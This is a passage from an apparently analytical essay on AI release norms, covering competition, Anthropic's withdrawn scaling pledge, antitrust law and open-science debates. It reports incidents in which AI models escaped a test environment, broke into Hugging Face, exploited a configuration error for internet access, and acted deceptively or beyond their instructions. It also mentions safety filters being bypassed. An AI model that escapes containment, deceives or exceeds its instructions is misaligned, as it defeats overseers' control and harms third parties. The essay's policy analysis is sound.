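These events closely resemble the race that Askell and colleagues had described. Google already had similar technology but had been slow to offer it to the public, and it changed its plans when a rival released ChatGPT. But that release came almost six months after the joint statement and more than eighteen months after Partnership on AI's white paper. The race that followed may help explain why nobody turned these texts into stronger rules in 2023, but it cannot explain why they were weak from the start.

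Google and Microsoft also hurried to release chatbots that ran on their own servers, not to publish the weights behind them. Competition made some companies more secretive. According to the Washington Post, Dean told Google's researchers in February 2023 that the company would publish papers only after it had turned the work into products.

OpenAI went further in March 2023. It withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from the model's technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, although he expected that to change.

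OpenAI also showed some restraint in the same launch. It reported spending eight months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before release, partly because it worried that a race would lower safety standards. It had also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competitors. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI did not wait.

Competition thus gave API sellers commercial reasons to resist a norm that required disclosure, and gave companies that benefited from openness reasons to resist one that restricted the release of weights. It seems unlikely that these companies all wanted the same rule and lacked only the confidence to adopt it.

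### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which dated from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did, though competition ought to make such a promise difficult.

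Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards and others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

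Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge supports the competition explanation more directly than anything from 2020 to 2022, because the company named its rivals as a reason. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before competition had made it hard to keep. It had put its existing safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost.

Competition was also only part of the company's explanation. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not confidently say the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Ambiguous tests would have been a problem even without competitors. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation,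 and doubted that any company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. These terms address trust and exposure, since Anthropic promises to wait only when it has little to lose by waiting. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. An outside rule would matter most when a close rival is careless, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case.

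### Restraint without a rule

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work after incidents in the summer of 2026, including one in July in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said this pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The pause was short, with training restarting on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

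That September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." OpenAI withheld the model in a year of intense competition, although no statute required it to.

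The payoff model can explain these decisions. A company whose agents have broken into others' systems faces the prospect of lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, all of which make carelessness less profitable. An agent that misreports what it has done is also a poor product. But if we interpret every act of restraint as a sign that the payoffs changed, no event could count against the model.

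Anthropic's next decision is harder to explain this way. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so it had new shareholders to answer to. Smaller-scale research continued, but Anthropic delayed the main training without securing a matching delay from anyone else.

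Competition therefore does not always prevent restraint, but it may still discourage companies from promising it in advance. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart training, and Anthropic could do the same in January. A company that can end its pause at any time can limit its losses. If it makes an unconditional promise, its losses depend on its rivals' choices, which it can't know beforehand.

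Employees and executives at these companies have described the same difficulty. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all the companies together. OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take longer to test do not lose out. Amodei wanted Congress to act because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

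David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many companies that make small custom models could not. Safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. That is a reason to include small developers in a rule, but it does not answer Sacks's point about cost. If challengers gain the most from releasing, as in the worked example, the companies for which compliance is most expensive will also need the largest penalty to make them comply.

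## Did antitrust law stand in the way?

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave advice to the whole industry but made no commitments to each other, possibly for a legal reason. They sold competing products, and competitors who agree to limit what they sell can violate antitrust law.

### What competitors may not agree to do

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", though courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, a court will normally treat the agreement as illegal "per se", without examining its effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit generally pays three times the damage it caused.

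A company that decides alone to withhold a model does not violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement. But a unilateral decision can be hard to distinguish from an agreement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, pointed out that OpenAI could stop competing by its own decision, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help. The two might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

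In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court limited the use of safety as a defence in antitrust cases. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that such bidding would tempt them to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence, holding that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition. Defendants therefore could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and anyone who wanted an exception for dangerous products would have to ask Congress.

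The engineers' argument closely resembles the usual case for release norms. Askell and colleagues had warned that competition could push AI developers to cut their testing, and an agreement to slow down would aim to remove that pressure. A court would probably not accept that the public is safer when developers compete less. Safety can still count in a developer's favour if it makes the product better or helps buyers compare products, and a shared test for dangerous behaviour might do both.

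The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes agreements to limit or control "technical development". Companies can still defend an agreement under Article 101(3) if they meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
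- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The agreement restricts competition no more than necessary.
- Enough competition remains in the market.

In principle, companies can use this defence even if the purpose of their agreement was to restrict competition, but they rarely succeed. The condition about consumers poses a problem for a release norm, which may mostly protect people who never use the model.

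### Fourteen ways to cooperate

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield examined fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies under EU law. They called the conflict between cooperation and competition law potentially significant but "underexplored". Hua was an antitrust lawyer, and Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their article appeared in spring 2021, at about the same time as Partnership on AI's white paper.

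Some proposals were for a future with far more advanced AI. These included the promise in OpenAI's charter and a "windfall clause", under which companies would share out extraordinary profits from AI. Companies could make such promises early and act on them much later. Other proposals, such as agreements between competitors, mutual monitoring, exchanges of information and common standards, could start immediately and build trust.

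Hua and Belfield concluded that companies could pursue these strategies without serious legal problems "if structured carefully". They set out to find lawful ways to cooperate, and did not try to estimate how likely companies were to use them. They also warned that EU law reaches any foreign company with customers in Europe, that the fine for a breach can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and that private claims can exceed the fine. They wrote that legal uncertainty could put companies off even if no authority ever investigated.

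Developers could set a release norm by issuing a common standard, exchanging information or making a direct agreement, and their legal risk would depend on which they chose.

### Advice, information and delay

Publishing shared advice carries the least antitrust risk. The joint statement of June 2022 recommended safeguards and left each provider to decide whether to adopt them. It did not set prices or release dates. Such advice would become risky if the companies used it to hide a private agreement or exclude a rival.

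Companies have used safety standards to exclude competitors before. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that one of them, Allied Tube, had no immunity from an antitrust claim. Companies that sell API access could similarly exclude open-weight developers by writing a release standard that required rate limits and monitoring, which work only on a developer's own servers.

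Exchanging information about misuse is somewhat riskier, and the risk depends on what the companies share. In April 2014 the two federal antitrust enforcers, the FTC and the Justice Department, published a statement on cybersecurity. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the agencies thought that sharing technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They contrasted these details with prices, costs, customers and strategic plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law.

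By analogy, two API providers could probably have told each other in 2021 how spammers were getting around their filters. Sharing the launch date and abilities of an unreleased model would have carried a larger antitrust risk. That is a problem for release norms, because a warning about a dangerous ability is most useful before release.

Large developers have since set up an exchange of this kind through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, although they had no antitrust exemption for AI safety.

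An agreement to delay or withhold a model carries by far the most antitrust risk. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but also that a court could readily see it as a restriction of output. The law firm Holland & Knight takes a similar view of agreements to slow development. If a court found that the companies had agreed only to slow down, their reasons would probably not excuse them. The firm contrasts this with companies that invest jointly in safety research but each set their own timetable.

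Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to an agreement that limits output, weighing its effects on competition instead of treating it as illegal per se. The Supreme Court did this in 1984 with a limit on televised college football games, because teams cannot play a sport at all without agreeing on some restrictions, but it still struck the limit down. AI developers would find it hard to make the same argument, since each of them can build and sell a model alone.

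The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, would not help much either. It guarantees qualifying projects review under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements that restrict output.

It is harder to classify an agreement that no developer will publish weights until an outside laboratory has tested the model. The agreement sets a safety standard but also delays any developer whose model fails the test. Developers could defend the agreement more easily if the laboratory were independent and open to any company, and if each developer still chose its own release date.

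The law also restricts joint enforcement by suppliers. A cloud company could decide on its own not to rent processors to a careless developer, but if all the cloud companies agreed to refuse, the developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until their pay rose, although they argued that higher pay would improve the defence of poor clients.

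### How uncertainty can prevent a lawful agreement

Companies may avoid an agreement that a court would uphold, because they can't be sure of the outcome and a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. In the earlier example of two equal developers, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both release, so each gains 2 from mutual restraint. Suppose an agreement to hold back has a 10% chance of costing each developer 25 in legal losses. The expected loss is 2.5, which is more than the gain, so neither will sign. If official guidance reduced the chance to 4%, the expected loss would fall to 1 and the agreement would be worth making.

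These figures are illustrative. A small chance of a very large penalty can outweigh a moderate benefit, so the agencies' view of a typical case may not reassure a company.

Legal uncertainty can also be an excuse. A challenger that profits from releasing its model would refuse to join an agreement even if antitrust law did not exist, but it could cite legal risk as its reason. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supported a 2026 bill to protect cooperation on AI security, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

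It is hard to tell from outside whether a lab is worried about antitrust regulators or protecting commercial secrets. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain the limit, but ordinary commercial secrecy would explain it just as well.

### Antitrust and the norms of 2020–2022

Antitrust law is a weak explanation for why the norms proposed in 2021 and 2022 were modest. The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed posed little antitrust risk, and they did not mention antitrust law. The board would have opened closed models to more researchers, whereas antitrust law mainly targets agreements that reduce supply. The board might have needed precautions if employees of rival companies had sat on it and learned about unreleased models, but it could still have gone ahead.

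The joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs shows that competitors could at least publish common advice. Antitrust law may well have discouraged them from adding a mutual promise to withhold weights, but it did not stop any of them from promising on its own to follow the advice.

Developers had other lawful ways to create stronger duties. Any of them could have signed a contract giving an outside laboratory a say over release. They could also have jointly asked Congress for a law on release, since American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even by companies that hope the law will hurt their rivals. The university researchers, conferences and volunteer groups involved in these debates did not sell competing products, so they had much less reason to worry about Section 1.

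Official guidance was also better in those years than it later became. In 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department published general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, with "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to harm competition, and they did not withdraw the guidelines until December 2024. A company with a specific plan could also have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. None of the three texts contained a plan for a joint delay that the department could have reviewed.

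Large companies had some reason to worry about antitrust law. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 and the FTC sued Facebook that December, both for illegal monopolisation. An agreement with rivals to withhold AI models could have looked like further anticompetitive conduct. OpenAI's researchers also seem to have known about the legal problem early, because Hua and Belfield list the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues among earlier work on AI cooperation and competition law.

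Evidence that a group knew about a legal risk does not show that it weakened its proposal as a result. Without direct evidence, such as a memo from a company's lawyers or a participant's account of a promise removed on their advice, the claim that lawyers weakened the norms is a guess. Companies usually keep such advice confidential, so the absence of antitrust from a published text does not prove that nobody discussed it. But the reasons the groups gave in public were the lack of consensus among researchers and the novelty of the technology.

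In 2023, Anthropic publicly asked regulators to explain what safety coordination antitrust law allowed. By then, the proposals of 2021 and 2022 had failed to become binding.

### The dispute over a waiver

The question became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, supported it the same day.

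Amodei proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight describes in detail. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to employees', which requires no agreement between competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and limits, which could cover the computing power used for training and the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would extend this coordination to the rest of the world. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging".

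He wanted the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reported. Companies later appear to have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. This does not necessarily contradict Amodei. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks concerned cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. Companies face much less legal risk in discussing how to test a model than in agreeing on when to train the next one.

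FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of the request. Speaking for himself on 15 September, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". However, he does not oppose all cooperation between competitors. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines.

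Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, also objected to special treatment for AI and argued that existing law covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating and that legitimate work on security needed no exemption. Officials from different administrations raised these objections, so the resistance was not simply partisan.

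Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere had earlier joined OpenAI and AI21 Labs in issuing joint advice in 2022. The two positions are compatible because other companies were free to ignore that advice, whereas an agreement among the largest developers could shape the market for everyone else, including Cohere.

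The Justice Department was more open to giving guidance. Stanley Woodward, who was leading its antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and said that any leading laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". He pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, which is a good model for sharing information about threats. But as the analysis on Mondaq notes, it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

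A waiver from the US government would not protect a company from an EU case under Article 101, so any developer with European customers would still face some legal risk. The EU's top antitrust official argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### The lawsuit and the bill

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, as TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reported. The users claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so made AI subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,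 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs must prove that an agreement existed. Several chief executives endorsed the same essay, but companies can share an opinion without promising each other anything. The pauses described earlier also look at least partly unilateral, since OpenAI restarted training when it chose to.

By mid-November the court had decided only a procedural point. On 16 November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI, which had also invoked arbitration, separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether a coordinated slowdown is legal.

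The lawsuit nevertheless strengthens the case for a statute. The FTC and the Justice Department issue guidance on how they intend to enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, so customers could still have sued even if both agencies had approved the companies' discussions in advance.

In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would give companies more protection by creating an affirmative defence. To use it, a company would have to show in court that it met the bill's conditions. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) says that developers are often the first to detect foreign attempts to copy their models, but hesitate to coordinate a response with competitors. Bloomberg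 reported that the bill also covered loss of control over AI systems and cyber and biological threats.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Their argument holds even if such work is legal today, as long as fear of lawsuits makes companies share less than they should.

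The bill may also protect more than information sharing. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, describes protection for "limited delays or restrictions" in response to specified security risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the danger. A joint delay after the discovery of a serious vulnerability might qualify, but a general agreement to develop AI more slowly would be much harder to fit within those limits.

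*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports an informal survey of unnamed antitrust experts. Most rejected an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that Congress might write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies could change their guidance more easily. The same expert cited the *Professional Engineers* decision and doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all.

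Antitrust agencies can explain how they read the law and decline to bring cases, but they can't create an exemption that Congress has not enacted. Their guidance could reassure companies about joint testing or warnings of misuse, but it could not make an illegal agreement to withhold models lawful.

The FTC and the Justice Department were already considering new general guidelines before the dispute. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to cover cooperation on AI safety and security in them. The Chamber's experts were still asking for such guidance in mid-November, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by then.

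The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption will appear in the final version. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House had passed its defence bill by early November, but the Senate had not begun debating its own. Even the exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, in force since 2015, was due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

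An exemption would let developers agree on a delay, but a company that gained from releasing its model could still refuse to take part. One of the Chamber's experts therefore preferred direct regulation of AI to any exemption. If a statute required every developer to test its models before release, companies would not need an agreement with each other and would avoid the legal risk of making one.

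## Why did open-science researchers reject restrictions on release?

Unlike the companies that profited from publishing their models, many of the people who argued for openness between 2019 and 2022 were academics and volunteers with no models to sell. They said that science needs models outsiders can inspect, that safety research needs the weights, that restriction concentrates power, and that a company that sells access is a poor judge of who can safely have it.

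### The exchange over GPT-2

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, most academic language researchers reacted badly. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that many thought the company was trying to generate hype. The Gradient then published an essay from each side, both by Stanford researchers.

*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (Zhang, The Gradient, 2019) distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Zhang argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little lasting damage because everyone knows what it does. Zhang thought GPT-2 was more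 like Photoshop, and that none of the samples OpenAI had shown was good enough to misuse directly.

Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that people can learn to distrust photographs because they mostly inform each other in words. If they had to distrust writing too, they would have little left to rely on. He worried most about fake grassroots support. Automated campaigns could be detected because they repeated the same wording, and varied comments required human writers, but a model like GPT-2 could produce them cheaply.

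Zhang's and Zelikman's positions were closer than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay for an especially dangerous deceptive technology if OpenAI committed to a release date. Zelikman would have given the model to some non-profit institutions, under contract, for specific research. OpenAI eventually did much of both, although it had not named a final date in February.

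Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, could not decide whether GPT-2 should be withheld. He estimated that training a similar model would cost about $100,000, so withholding it would delay a foreign government by a few months but shut out small organisations that might help build defences. However, security researchers usually warn people about a flaw before publishing the details, and he did not want AI researchers to adopt a norm of releasing threats without warning.

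### Models that outsiders can inspect

Zhang argued that researchers must be able to check extraordinary claims, because even if OpenAI's reputation might be enough for people to believe its result, other laboratories would sometimes lie. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, made a scientific case for openness. When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can check whether the model trained on their writing, or whether an apparently original answer was already in the data. Biderman also noted that different papers report different scores for the same model on the same test. Outsiders can resolve these differences only if they can see how each team ran the test.

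Her best example was Minerva, a model for mathematics that Google developed in 2022. Mathematicians could not use it, and academics who had helped Google build another model on it lost access when the project ended.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) gave the most developed reply. Under structured access, people use a model through an interface that prevents them from copying it or removing its safeguards. Shevlane thought scientists could still study the model under this arrangement. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could also get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. Liang and colleagues similarly suggested letting researchers work with the weights on machines that the developer controls.

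Structured access would meet much of the scientific objection, but in 2022 it was mostly a plan. Shevlane described it as in its infancy, and left open how much a researcher could see without learning enough to copy the model. Remote access also lasts only as long as the developer keeps the model running. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody outside can repeat an experiment on them.

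Open weights only partly satisfy the scientific argument. To find out how a model acquires a bias, researchers have to compare its behaviour with its training data, which many developers of open-weight models keep secret, a practice Biderman also complained about. Her argument therefore supports a duty to disclose data and test methods at least as strongly as it supports publishing weights, and a developer could disclose those without letting anyone download the model.

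### Weights for safety research

EleutherAI defended its plan to build and publish a model like GPT-3 on safety grounds in its 2021 post *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The group thought that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be a much larger version of existing models, and that researchers should therefore study those models closely while they were still fairly harmless. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, needs the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. Because GPT-3 had already been in use without a catastrophe, EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous".

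Researchers did use open models in this way. Kapoor and colleagues list a study that traced one of GPT-2's abilities to specific internal components, work on watermarks that identify machine-written text, and an attack that researchers developed on open models and then used successfully against closed ones. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the attack's creators, concluded that closed models are not necessarily more secure, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023). The attack supports EleutherAI's argument, since open weights helped to expose a weakness in commercial products. But malicious users can also use open weights to develop such attacks.

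The main objection to publishing weights is that a developer cannot take them back if its judgement proves wrong. Shevlane stressed how hard it is to predict what people will do with a technology. He also doubted that a developer could publish only the harmless part of a model. Microsoft researchers had tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of it.

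Stable Diffusion is a more serious example. Stability AI had added filters against sexual images, but users with the weights easily bypassed them and made pornography, including images resembling real people who had not consented. EleutherAI's confidence that GPT-3 would not end the world was reasonable, but a model can do a lot of harm without being that dangerous.

### The limits they accepted

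EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the group did not say at what size between the two it would stop releasing models.

Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) included a passage headed "Not Everything Should Be Public" in *EleutherAI*, their account of the group's first two years. They wrote that members considered major releases carefully, but that anyone could read the group's research discussions as they happened, so nobody could vet them all and the group relied on members to share information responsibly. At the 2023 workshop reported by Stanford HAI, Biderman said she did not think it "essential for everyone to be fully transparent about everything", as long as some developers were.

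These are real concessions but not binding ones, because EleutherAI alone would have decided when a model was too dangerous to publish.

### Openness and power

EleutherAI's founders also worried about who would control language models. Phang and colleagues recalled that they wanted a model as capable as GPT-3 to be available for public use and study, so that companies could not hide its dangers. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, told VentureBeat that he wanted academics to have access "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs". Kapoor and colleagues later argued more generally that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say, whereas people who have a model's weights can change its behaviour to suit their needs.

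Shevlane doubted that publishing a model distributes power in this way. Borrowing a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he argued that publication gives each user the freedom to use the model, but no power over how anyone else uses it. A person harmed by a published model therefore has no say in how others use it. He also thought that wider availability often helps those who are already powerful. For example, an employer can use AI to monitor its staff, but an employee with the same software can't install it on the boss's computer.

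Openness also leaves other sources of power in place. *Open for Business* (2023), by Widder, West and Whittaker, found that companies often used the word "open" as marketing, including for systems that offered little transparency. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. They thought open models might increase competition among companies that build products on them, but were unlikely to reduce a few companies' control over chips and computing power.

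Liang and colleagues objected to using "democratisation" to mean that anyone could have a model. They understood democracy as collective government by fair procedures, so a community could democratically decide to keep a model closed.

That distinction is sound, but no such procedure existed in 2022, so keeping a model closed left the decision with the developer, not the public. Shevlane himself wrote that only a wider governance framework could distribute the power that structured access gives to developers. Until such a framework existed, researchers who distrusted the developers had good reason to prefer their own copies of the models.

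### Companies as judges

Researchers had particular reason to distrust OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to publish their work and to share any patents with the world, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness*, but by 2020 it was selling access to GPT-3.

EleutherAI argued that it costs a large company "little to nothing" to put a model behind a commercial API and claim to have contributed to safety. It thought the alarm about language models resembled security theatre, because troll farms and social media recommendation algorithms were more serious threats and got less attention. Biderman told the senators that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the limits of their models. She gave no figures, but a company that can approve and suspend the researchers who test its models has an obvious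 conflict of interest.

Shevlane acknowledged this conflict and suggested that governments could set the rules on access, or that a central organisation could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use them and for what. The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed a few months later was a modest step in this direction, since it would have brought outsiders into decisions about researchers' access.

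Liang and colleagues wanted the board to draw members from universities, industry and civil society, to represent a range of institutions and demographic groups, and to understand both the technology and its social effects. They wrote that the public would "rightfully" distrust a board that developers dominated. They also feared that a board without developers would lose touch with reality and get little done.

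The board needed developers because they held the models and no law required them to share. It therefore had to offer them advice, help from outside researchers and a way to share responsibility for difficult decisions. Their participation meant that each developer would help to judge requests to study its own product. If a researcher asked to test whether a model reveals personal information from its training data, the developer would make the final decision, even though the results might embarrass it.

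A stricter design could have let the developer answer technical questions but not vote, and required it by contract to accept the independent members' decision. Researchers would have had more reason to trust such a board, but fewer developers would probably have joined. Liang and colleagues put developer participation ahead of independence, which was understandable because the board could not compel anyone.

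The proposal's acknowledgements list Biderman, Shevlane and Google's Jeff Dean among those who gave feedback. They did not necessarily endorse the proposal, but Biderman, a leading advocate of openness, was able to comment on it.

### An older norm

In 2019, many AI researchers already followed a release norm of publishing their work. In 2001, forty researchers had resigned from the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a journal that charged for access, to support a free alternative. Phang and colleagues called the resignations a watershed that showed the field's commitment to openness. Ré wrote in *AI's Linux Moment* (2023) that AI has had a strong open-source tradition since the start of the deep learning era. Zhang believed that OpenAI, with GPT-2, was the first AI laboratory to refuse to open-source its work in the name of safety.

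The resignations concerned access to papers, which, unlike language models, cannot be used to generate spam. Still, researchers who had learned that good scientists share their work naturally extended the principle to code and then to weights. They could enforce it by criticising laboratories that withheld their models, doubting results they could not check, and building on other people's work instead. CoreWeave also made publication a condition of its agreement with EleutherAI. The proposals for restraint had no comparable means of enforcement.

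VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported in 2019 that people from Microsoft, Google and IBM had created the Responsible AI Licences because they no longer saw open source as an unquestionable good. BLOOM had a licence of this kind, so developers could sometimes combine openness with restrictions.

It is harder to show that open-science researchers blocked a stricter norm. The best evidence would be a draft that imposed a firm duty on developers and was weakened after objections, and the three texts of 2021 and 2022 record no such change. Partnership on AI did find strong disagreement among researchers, which probably encouraged it to ask for less. But EleutherAI had no veto over what OpenAI, Cohere or Google promised, and researchers who wanted access to closed models had reason to welcome the review board.

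Open-science researchers expressed a rival norm of openness that was well established in universities and volunteer groups. Like the new norms for restricting release, which could not make anyone hold back, it was too weak to make the large companies publish. Google and OpenAI kept their largest models closed and continued to attract researchers and customers. Biderman told the Senate forum that all the incentives favoured less openness.

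### Measuring the added risk

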